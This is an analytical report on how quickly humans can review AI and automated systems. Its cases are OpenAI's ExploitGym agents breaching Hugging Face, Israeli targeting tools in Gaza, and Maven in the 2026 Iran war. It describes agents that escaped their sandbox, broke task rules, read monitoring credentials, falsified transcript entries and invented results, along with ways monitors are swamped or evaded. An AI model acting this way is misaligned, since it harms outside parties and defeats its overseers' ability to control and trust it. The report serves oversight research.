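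Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting login details that did not work. The operators had to validate the results, and because there were few checkpoints, an error made early in a stage could persist until a person next reviewed the work.

The defenders also worked more slowly than the model. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out its extent, closing accounts as it found them.

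### How a test turned into an attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests whether an agent can break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. OpenAI ran it in July 2026 on an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to be cut off from the internet and other agents.

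Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, and later that they could reach the internet through it. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

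METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated the incident with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack's main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

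The table puts the main events in order, in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One agent, in training, tried and failed to get around the internet block | |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the shared service | An OpenAI team noticed the messages and some banned internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator rights over the shared service | An alert went off, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
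| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic made the service crash | Responders found the break-in and took the service offline |
| 7–8 July | Agents reached the internet again by 00:06 on 8 July | OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11 July | Agents extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 and ran a first command on one at 16:07 | |
| 13 July | The attack ended | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access |
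| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own network | An alert went off at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

The victim stopped the attack about two days after the first data leaked. OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers nine days after that leak.

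The timeline of the agents' actions is well supported. METR's investigators read agent transcripts that confirm the cut-off on 13 July. Hugging Face's records begin on 9 July. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that Hugging Face dates the agents' first top-level command on an outside machine to 04:01 that day, while OpenAI first confirms such access at 11:34. The timeline of when people noticed and responded relies mostly on OpenAI's own account. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the investigation, notes that its agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response.

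### Three warnings before the attack

Slow detection explains only part of the delay. People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, all before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

The most instructive warning came in June, when a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. The responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the shared service both as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. They had most of the important facts two weeks before the attack, yet the advice was still to let the test continue. OpenAI does not explain why, but one plausible reason is that scanning looks normal during a hacking test. A military unit running an offensive cyber agent would have the same difficulty, because the agent's ordinary work would set off the alarms meant to reveal misconduct.

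On 5 July the responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the routes they knew about. But the leaders of the incident response did not understand the significance of the messages between agents. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and less than two days later agents had found a new way out. The responders had treated the problem as a software flaw and repaired it, but the agents that had exploited the flaw continued working on the same impossible tasks.

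The attack as a whole was also slow enough for people to follow. Fortune (2026) reports Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. That averages about 2.4 actions a minute over the five days from 9 to 13 July. If each action takes 10 seconds to review, the earlier load formula gives 24 seconds of review per minute, less than half of one reviewer's time.

The job was harder than that average suggests, because the actions came in bursts and a reviewer would have had to pick them out from the work of tens of thousands of agents. The reviewer could have judged few of these actions in 10 seconds. The agents used failures to decide what to try next, but a single failed attempt to open a file looks harmless. Hugging Face said that such agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret".

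METR's own work shows how hard interpretation is. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most very long. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 of free computing credit. The agents made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch. One agent summarised a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious.

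About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries the agents falsified. Every falsification METR found was a small, obvious test, though METR could not rule out subtler ones. A reviewer who reads the log afterwards therefore needs a record the agent cannot alter. So does a reviewer who approves actions beforehand, since approval means little if the system runs something other than what the screen displays.

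### Time-to-review-and-patch

A monitor can flag an action correctly and still fail to prevent harm if nobody acts on the flag. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, call the delay between a correct flag and effective human action "time-to-review-and-patch". They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI monitors, and they want AI companies to report this delay to governments. To measure it they add up three lags, including the one before the flag:

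time-to-review-and-patch = time from action to flag + time from flag to human review + time from review to fix

During audit latency the proposed action is on hold, but during time-to-review-and-patch the agent is free to keep acting.

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes later. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets at 14:43, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had full control of an underlying machine, and at 16:48 they created a new administrator account, which staff deleted at 00:55 the next morning. If staff had stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, they would probably have prevented all three steps. OpenAI does not say how much of the delay passed before a person first looked at the alert.

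Pistillo and colleagues quote OpenAI's account of a later incident, disclosed in September 2026. A monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI ended the run two and a half hours after that. Deciding what to do and carrying it out took almost 90% of the total time, so a faster monitor would have saved very little.

### Why a burst of flags slows everything down

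Reviewers can keep up with a steady flow of flags and still fall far behind after a burst, because the usual flags keep arriving while they work through the extra ones:

time to clear a burst = extra flags ÷ (flags reviewed per day − usual new flags per day)

Suppose a team can review 50 flags a day and usually receives 40. If an incident adds 500 flags, the team can review only 10 of them a day on top of its usual work, so it needs 50 days to catch up. If it reviewed only the incident's flags, it would finish in 10 days, but the other flags would go unreviewed during that time, and one of those might matter more.

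Agents can also add to the backlog while they wait for review. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the Hugging Face attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. A monitor watching them would have raised hundreds of flags within hours, and the backlog would have kept growing if the agents still running triggered new flags faster than people cleared them.

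In a more extreme example from Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's staff review about 50 agent transcripts a week, chosen from roughly 100,000 that its monitors flag. At that pace, they would need 100 weeks to review 5,000 flagged transcripts from one incident.

It is a useful warning but a poor forecast. Fifty a week is what the staff review in ordinary times, after software has filtered the flags, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could speed up in an emergency. More importantly, flags from one incident often share a cause. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were all running the same test, so one order to stop it would have dealt with hundreds of flags at once. During a burst of flags, reviewers therefore first need to recognise that the flags belong together and find someone with the authority to stop all the agents involved. OpenAI's staff linked the scanning to ExploitGym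 on 27 June but did not stop the run.

In war, an enemy could feed an agent confusing inputs to set off a burst of false alarms. The burst might hide a real alarm or lead the operators to raise the threshold for a flag.

### What OpenAI changed

Before the incident, OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning mainly when staff used them for coding. It has since extended this monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every use in which a model has tools. Its goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts now page someone at any hour.

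The more important change is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of a page that the alert is false. The June test continued because nobody thought it had to stop, but under the new rule the same doubt should lead staff to pause it. OpenAI is also building tools that halt every test of a given type at once, and others that end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

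OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the company is judging its own system on a case it has already studied. A page would also have helped only if someone then stopped the test, and the June alert reached staff two weeks before the breach but did not prevent it. The September incident also gives some reason for doubt. That run appears to have continued for five times the 30 minutes OpenAI had announced in August, though staff may have paused it before ending it, or the alert may have fallen outside the rule.

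OpenAI already had something closer to a pre-execution audit, but it was not running during the tests. Its Codex coding product has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model examines actions that need special permission before they run and can block a risky action or ask the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it checked from the incident.

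Pistillo and colleagues point out that when only single actions are blocked, the agent can keep looking for a way around the block at machine speed. If a reviewer stops 99% of attempts, an agent that makes a hundred will get one through on average. The operator should therefore treat repeated blocks as evidence about the agent and suspend it after a few.

### Unrequested actions in British tests

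The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran into a similar problem in 2026. It gave agents a simulated network to break into and open internet access. According to OpenAI's account of outside tests of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions beyond the simulated network while looking for a way in. In one, it used an access credential that another laboratory's agent had left in public.

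The institute considers one possible cause to be that it had not explicitly told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet. The two actions show that a model will sometimes go outside its task under these conditions, but they do not give military planners a usable rate.

Clearer instructions would probably help, though the Hugging Face case shows their limits. According to METR, the ExploitGym instructions made it clear that an agent could use only the specified flaw. The agents discussed this rule at length, recognised that the attack was outside their task, and joined in anyway. However, when OpenAI later reran ExploitGym in preliminary experiments with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products, the models' tendency to break into nearby systems fell to less than 1% of its earlier level.

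Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, has reported that its models hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### How military networks differ

These figures can't be used to predict how often a military agent would misbehave. Training had made the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack unusually persistent, and OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards on tasks that were often impossible. An armed force would choose its own model, tools and permissions. The number of agents might range from one or two in an air-defence battery, too few to form a group of 700, to thousands in a cyber command.

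When OpenAI pauses a test, it loses some computing time and perhaps a few days of research. A military force that pauses an agent defending its networks may let an attacker in, and if it pauses one halfway through an operation, it may lose access to the target. A 30-minute pause fits easily into preparation for a cyber operation, because government approval takes days or weeks, but a missile crew with 58 seconds would not have time for one.

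The operator also has to be able to reach the agent to stop it. OpenAI's agents ran on the company's own computers, where staff could shut them down. An agent inside a foreign network, or on a drone whose radio link an enemy is jamming, may never receive the order to stop. Such an agent needs permission that expires automatically, as in the earlier jamming example.

OpenAI mobilised teams from across the company and hired an outside security firm, CrowdStrike, to help investigate. Staffing could make military review better or worse. A large cyber headquarters may have trained people on watch day and night, while a ship's crew in combat may have one person watching the agent alongside other duties.

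OpenAI also had help from the victim, Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. A foreign government that discovers an American agent on its network is unlikely to be so helpful. It may keep quiet and study the agent, or treat the intrusion as deliberate and retaliate before the agent's operators know anything has gone wrong.

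## Targeting in Gaza after 7 October 2023: how review was shortened

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking some 250 hostages. Within hours, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) loosened the rules for approving air strikes in Gaza. Within weeks, according to some officers, the check on whether a person was a legitimate target had shrunk to a few seconds. Most of the people those officers describe reviewing were at home, so the officers, unlike the Patriot crews, did not have to decide before an incoming missile hit.

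Human Rights Watch (2024) describes Lavender and Gospel, the two best-known software systems in this case, as data-processing tools that recommend targets, while people decide on each attack and carry it out. They are not AI agents, but they are relevant to the review of agents because officers had to judge many machine-generated proposals.

No outsider has examined either system. Most of the detail comes from interviews with anonymous soldiers, and the IDF rejects much of it. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, relied on six intelligence officers. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times team investigation, drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials and on dozens of military records.

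### Review before the war

The military kept a "target bank", a database of people and places that analysts had researched in advance. According to The Washington Post, analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target before it entered the bank. A former chief of staff said that analysts used to add about 50 targets in Gaza a year.

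Killing someone at home took more work. Abraham's sources say that the army reserved such strikes for senior commanders, because they often meant killing the family too. The list of these targets held a few dozen names. For each one, an officer had to cross-check the evidence of the man's rank, find his address and establish that he was there at the time.

Kingsley reports that before 7 October 2023, Israeli officers often approved strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths. Sometimes they could risk up to five, and rarely ten or more, although the actual toll was sometimes much higher. In 2014, the military phoned two neighbours of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and dropped a small warning projectile on his house before destroying it. Everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023, the military gave no warning before it bombed the house he was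 visiting, killing him and 20 relatives.

### The new rules

The table gives the main changes. All but the Lavender entry come from Kingsley, whose team had officers confirm the orders it obtained.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2023, 1 p.m. | Mid-ranking officers may strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and risk up to 20 civilians each time. Warning shots become optional |
| 8 October | Strikes may together endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
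| 10 October | The military removes the daily limit |
| About 21 October | Officers may adopt Lavender's lists without checking them independently, according to Abraham's sources. The IDF denies this |
| 5 November | Risking more than 10 civilians to hit a low-ranking militant who poses no imminent threat needs special permission |
| Late January 2024 | Nearly all such strikes need special permission, except those on the most senior commanders |

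After the first order, officers needed a senior commander's approval only for targets near a sensitive site such as a school or clinic. Senior generals, or sometimes politicians, still reviewed strikes that would endanger more than 100 civilians, and they approved a few.

Abraham's sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. One recalled that the limit fell to five after the first week, which made attacks difficult, and then rose again. The rule may have varied by date or unit.

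Two people told The Washington Post that when the war began, the military also cut the evidence required to confirm a prediction from Lavender about a person, from two pieces of human-derived intelligence to one. A soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any confirmation.

The IDF told The New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed, and told The Guardian that its legal policy had not. These statements are compatible because under the laws of war a member of an armed group is a lawful target whatever his rank, while the rules of engagement determine which lawful targets an officer may attack and at what risk to others.

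### What Lavender and Gospel produced

According to Abraham, Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Developers gave it data on known militants, and it searched for people with similar characteristics, such as being in a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often. Officers chose the score above which a person became a possible target. At its peak, the list of possible targets held about 37,000 people.

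Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, dealt mainly with places. It combined satellite images, intercepted calls and other data to suggest buildings, tunnels and rocket launchers as targets. The former chief of staff said it produced 100 targets a day. The systems overlapped, because Gospel's suggestions reportedly included the family homes of suspected militants. A separate tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the phones of marked people and alerted officers when those people came home.

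A reviewer can check some of Gospel's suggestions by looking at the same images. Lavender's score is harder to check because it rests on many small signs, each of which might have an innocent explanation. Human Rights Watch thinks such outputs are impossible to verify. But The Washington Post reports that an analyst could open the information behind a prediction, so a reviewer with time could at least have looked for obvious mistakes. Senior commanders had less information, since the reports they received did not show whether a finding came from software or from a person.

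Journalists give different accounts of Lavender. Kingsley's sources describe a database of phone numbers and addresses, which is close to the IDF's description, while Abraham and The Washington Post describe a scoring system. In a 2023 lecture, the head of the AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, presented a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants and ranked the results. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The lecture is the strongest evidence for the scoring account because a serving officer gave it before the war.

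### The accuracy check

According to Abraham, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They found that it was right about 90% of the time, and the army then let officers rely on it widely.

Checking a random sample of a few hundred names is a sensible way to get a rough estimate of a system's error rate. If the sample had 300 names, sampling error would put the true rate between about 7% and 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on a list of 37,000. The army apparently knew about errors on this scale and accepted them, and one officer said that "mistakes were treated statistically."

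A bigger problem is that the checkers may have counted some civilians as correctly marked. Abraham writes that they tested for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government and police. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included civil defence workers. If the checkers used the same loose definition, more than 10% of those marked may have been civilians under the laws of war.

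The result also applied only to the score threshold in use when the staff drew the sample. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold." Lowering the threshold adds people who look less like known militants, so errors should become more common. Sylvia (2025) argues that a low threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate even if the software works well. The army would have needed a new sample after each change, and none of Abraham's sources mentions one.

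Human Rights Watch points out that the laws of war presume a person to be a civilian. An officer cannot determine from an average error rate, such as one wrong name in ten, whether that presumption still holds for a particular person.

### Twenty seconds a name

B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each person and reviewed dozens a day. If every name on the list got the same,

37,000 names × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours

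One person could do that work in 26 eight-hour shifts. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the military's targeting centre early in the war, and that vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours. The next table divides the work equally among 300 people.

| Time per name | Total work | Work per soldier |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 41 minutes |
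| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | about 6 hours |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | about 15 eight-hour days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | about 77 eight-hour days |

This only shows the scale, because the soldiers had other work, including checking Gospel's suggestions, and nobody has established how many of the 37,000 people got a 20-second check or how many of them the military attacked.

In 20 seconds an officer can listen to part of a recorded call and tell whether the speaker is a man, and perhaps also read a name and an age. B. said officers checked only whether the speaker was a man, because Hamas's armed wing has no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake.

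He cannot find out in that time why the score is high, whether the man is a fighter or a policeman, or whether the phone still belongs to the person who made it suspicious. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. The voice check does not catch these mistakes, because the new user is also male. Kingsley reports that officers in some units confirmed a person as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in the armed wing, which could take days.

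The approval also included an assessment of the likely civilian harm, which B. said came after the 20 seconds. The most careful method was to trace the phones of a building's known residents, which could take more than an hour. Officers often lacked the time, and instead estimated the number of civilians inside from phone activity in the surrounding neighbourhood. On 16 November 2023 a strike hit a house in a largely empty part of Gaza City. Kingsley reckoned that the phone-activity model would have suggested that only a handful of civilians remained there. Two survivors counted 52 people inside, of whom at least 42 died. The military said that it had been aiming at a tunnel.

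### What the military says

In its published account of the two systems, the IDF (2024) states that a trained analyst must always identify the target and independently examine the basis for any suggestion from Gospel, and that neither tool can be the only basis for identifying a target. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's finding. An operational commander then weighs the strike's military advantage against its expected civilian harm and decides whether to carry it out. The IDF says the tools make analysis more accurate and reduce errors.

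The Israeli military calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denies that it is a list of people approved for attack. The military also told The Guardian that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", which is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 lecture.

On the remaining points, the IDF and the officers disagree less than they appear to, because the IDF mostly describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. At least eight officers told Kingsley's team that the amount of checking varied by unit. Three said that some units treated a person's presence in Lavender as sufficient confirmation. The IDF replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did it. They could have done so only if they knew how the analyst had reached his conclusion.

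How well the main claims are supported varies a good deal, and all of these rest on anonymous people:

- Four of Abraham's six officers gave the figure of 37,000 people.
- The 20 seconds comes from one officer, B.
- Several of Abraham's sources said that the only check on junior suspects was whether they were male, and one person told The Washington Post that this was so at certain times.
- The accuracy sample comes only from Abraham's sources.

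The Washington Post's sources may include some of the people who spoke to Abraham, so its agreement with his reporting is weaker support than it seems. The short checks probably did happen in some units, since three investigations found versions of them, but 20 seconds is one man's estimate of how long his own checks took. Later writers often drop that qualification. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, states as fact that operators in Gaza spent "mere seconds" on verification.

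### Why the checks got shorter

The military raised the limit on civilian harm on the first afternoon, before it had used up its target bank and two weeks before the reported accuracy check, so neither a shortage of targets nor trust in Lavender can explain that first order. A senior officer told Kingsley that the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat and also feared an invasion from Lebanon.

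Anger probably affected how officers applied the rules. A dozen officers recalled that some colleagues became less strict about procedure, and five senior officers described the mood with the phrase "harbu darbu", which means attacking an enemy without restraint. Others tried hard to keep to the old standards. B. gave the mood as a reason to prefer the software, saying he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

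The army created most of the review work by widening its definition of a target. Vetting forty senior commanders at five hours each takes 200 hours, about as long as vetting 37,000 names at 20 seconds each. Once the army had decided to pursue every member of the armed wing at home, it had to find far more reviewers, take far longer or check far less. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, gave a similar explanation to The National (2024). He said that if things were going wrong, the cause was the rules people had set rather than a malfunction in the machines. He also warned against jumping to conclusions.

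The evidence of a demand for targets comes from the widest range of sources. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley's team that the air force went through much of the target bank within days, and five said that their superiors encouraged many officers to propose a certain number of targets each day. B. said that superiors shouted at his team for more targets. Another of Abraham's sources added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The military itself advertised its output early in the ground offensive, when The Times of Israel quoted it as saying that hundreds of soldiers were producing new targets "on a large scale".

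The army dropped this particular check because it trusted the software. B. said his team checked Lavender's results at first but stopped after finding them mostly right. Automation bias may have played a part, but by these accounts the army dropped the check deliberately, knowing the error rate. Almost all the evidence comes from Abraham's sources.

The army had too few staff for a list of this length, but it also chose where to use them. Elite units got more time to find a few senior leaders, while units in the infantry divisions had very little time to find tens of thousands of junior fighters. An officer who defended the practice told Abraham that a junior militant was not worth the manpower and time.

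### How much time there was

Before bombing a man at home, an officer has to determine whether the man is a fighter, whether he is there now, and who is with him. Information about who is in the house goes out of date within hours, but whether the man is a fighter changes slowly, so analysts could have settled that days before any strike, starting with the most likely targets.

Rushing the check on a man's identity gained little when the strike then waited for hours, as it often did. B. said that the air force came at five in the morning to bomb the houses his team had marked. Eight officers told Kingsley's team that hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the strike. In mid-November the military bombed a house seven hours after it last checked on its target, a money changer. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

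Israel had military reasons to act quickly. Ground troops entered Gaza in late October, and killing fighters beforehand reduced the number who could attack them. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told The Washington Post that finding and destroying an enemy's capabilities faster makes a war shorter and less deadly. These are reasons to finish within days or weeks, which would still allow reviewers to spend much more than 20 seconds on each name.

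If analysts had spent an hour on each of the 37,000 people and caught half of the 10% whom Lavender had marked wrongly, they would have removed 1,850 people from the list, one for every 20 hours of work. Many of those people lived with families who would have been in the house when the bomb fell. The delay would have left some junior fighters alive a few weeks longer, which could have led to the deaths of Israeli soldiers once the ground offensive began.

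The military tightened its limits on civilian harm from November. Kingsley links the change to an international outcry and a need to save ammunition. Officers still did not need a superior's approval for most strikes that endangered up to ten civilians. It is unclear whether the units that had stopped checking Lavender's names ever started again.

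## The 2026 war with Iran: a thousand targets on the first day

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. In Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign, American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and carried out 13,000 strikes over 38 days. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), which takes the 13,000 figure from Pentagon data, puts the opening pace at more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One of the first-day targets was a primary school in the southern town of Minab.

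Palantir's Maven Smart System helped select the targets. It includes a language model and sends people proposals to approve in quick succession. This makes the campaign closer than the war in Gaza to a case of AI agents working under human review, though Maven is not an agent with its own access to weapons.

### From a detection to a decision

Maven draws on more than 150 data inputs. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, these included radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications, which the software combined into one picture of the battlefield. It can identify possible targets in this data and queue them for military leaders to consider. It can also identify the friendly unit best placed to attack and draft a plan covering the direction of attack and the munitions. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and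 AI officer, said in a video that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

The language model was Anthropic's Claude. When the war began, Anthropic and the Pentagon were already disputing its permitted uses. Sources told Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, that such tools sifted the data and flagged potential targets for commanders. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the region, used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" the first day's targets. Neither account specifies how much Claude generated new targets and how much it ranked existing ones. A model that ranks an existing list can misplace a target on it, but one that proposes new targets can also add a building that no analyst has looked at.

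A Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), lists the usual human participants: intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. The Maven software sits between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews, and people are involved in both. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions."

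These statements fit the other published accounts and describe a human in the loop, but they do not specify how long each person spent on a target or what that person could see when approving it.

Maven's record at recognising objects is some reason to check its targets carefully. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions. The software has probably changed since then. The figures also concern objects in images, so they may not apply to the building in Minab, which was already in the military's files.

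### One target every 86 seconds

A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If each target gets ten minutes of review,

1,000 targets × 10 minutes ÷ 1,440 minutes in a day = about 7 reviewers

working without a pause. The table repeats the sum for two other rates. The highest comes from a book on Project Maven, the programme behind the software, which Kane and Chaudhry cite for a claim of 5,000 targets in a single day.

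| Rate | Targets a day | One every | Reviewers kept busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 7 |
| Average over 38 days | 342 | about 4 minutes | 2.4 |
| Highest rate claimed | 5,000 | 17 seconds | 35 |

A headquarters running a war could staff seven reviewers, or even 35. If ten minutes were enough for each target, the pace of the campaign would not have forced anyone to skip the check.

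Ten minutes may not be enough, however, if the information on a target is old. Military staffs keep files on fixed targets such as bases, sometimes for many years. A reviewer with a current file only has to check that nothing has changed since. If the file is ten years old, somebody has to find new images, study them and perhaps ask another agency, which could take hours.

A mobile target, by contrast, such as a missile launcher on a truck, has no long-standing file for its present position and may move before the review is over. General Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor, said Centcom had built a system to "dynamically prosecute" more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. The phrase suggests targets found during operations, but it is unclear how many of the first day's targets were of this kind.

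The calculation is also based on one reviewer per target. If an analyst, an imagery specialist, a targeting officer, a lawyer and a commander each spend ten minutes on every target, about 35 people are working at any moment, which requires a staff of just over 100 in eight-hour shifts.

Strikes also don't arrive evenly. If 500 of them fall in the first two hours and must be reviewed in that time, ten minutes each takes about 42 reviewers. But planned strikes can be reviewed in advance. The United States chose when to start, so its staff could have spread the work over the preceding weeks. Two people working eight-hour days could give 1,000 targets ten minutes each in under two weeks.

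Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation of the Minab strike told Bloomberg that the time to finalise targets before the war was also short, because the administration had demanded an overwhelming assault in the last days of February. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. That is a serious reason to strike many targets at once, but it doesn't explain why the files on fixed sites were so old.

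### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Two sources briefed on the military's preliminary findings told Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore that Centcom had drawn up the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency (*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, 2026).

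The site had changed long before the war. The dates in the table come from that article, from a Washington Post analysis of satellite images carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and from the Bloomberg investigation.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the school and the base inside one compound |
| Mid-2015 to early 2016 | Builders add separate entrances, and by 2016 a fence divides the school from the base |
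| 2017–2018 | Images show a play area, then painted walls and a football pitch |
| 2019 | A US intelligence analyst records the changes |
| December 2025 | An image shows dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing |
| 28 February 2026 | The missiles hit the school |

Reports differ on the age of the target data. CNN reported in July that much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes, including the data on the base, was more than ten years old, according to Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. The New York Times reported that targeting officials had used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The reports may differ because the written record was older than the images. But seven-year-old images would date from about 2019, and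 commercial images from 2018 showed the football pitch. Either the military's images were older than reported, they were too poor to show the changes, or nobody looked at them closely.

The number of dead is also uncertain. Bloomberg reports more than 150, including at least 123 children. Amnesty International counts 156, including 120 children, and Iranian state media at least 168 children and 14 teachers, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people died, a figure that Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) repeats. Human Rights Watch matched some of the names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and caskets. In all these counts, most of the dead were children.

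The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun. The investigation's findings reached Centcom in April, according to CNN reporting carried by KEYT, a local broadcaster. A Centcom official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of the military.

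In October, sources said Pentagon leaders meant to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was ongoing. A draft House defence bill would require it to send the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. Because the report has not been released, almost everything known about the causes of the strike comes from anonymous officials.

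### The checks that did not stop it

The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The main database continued to list the site as a military facility and contained no sign of the analyst's note.

Straight Arrow News, citing CNN, reports that the targeting systems did give a more general warning, flagging some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review. Three sources said that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision had directly contributed to the strike on the school. Staff had begun updating the records before the war but had not finished. They started with mobile and higher-threat sites, which left fixed sites like the one in Minab largely unverified.

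That order made sense for finding launchers, which move. It did less to protect civilians, because the use of a fixed site can change, and a ten-year-old record of that use may be badly wrong.

If hundreds of records carried the same warning, a commander could not have used it to identify which of them concerned a school. If, for illustration, half of the 1,000 targets had a warning and an analyst needed an hour to recheck each one, the job would take 500 hours, or one ten-hour day for 50 analysts. A large headquarters could probably find that many, especially with help from the intelligence agencies. With fewer analysts, it could begin with buildings close to homes, schools and clinics and postpone strikes on any it had not rechecked.

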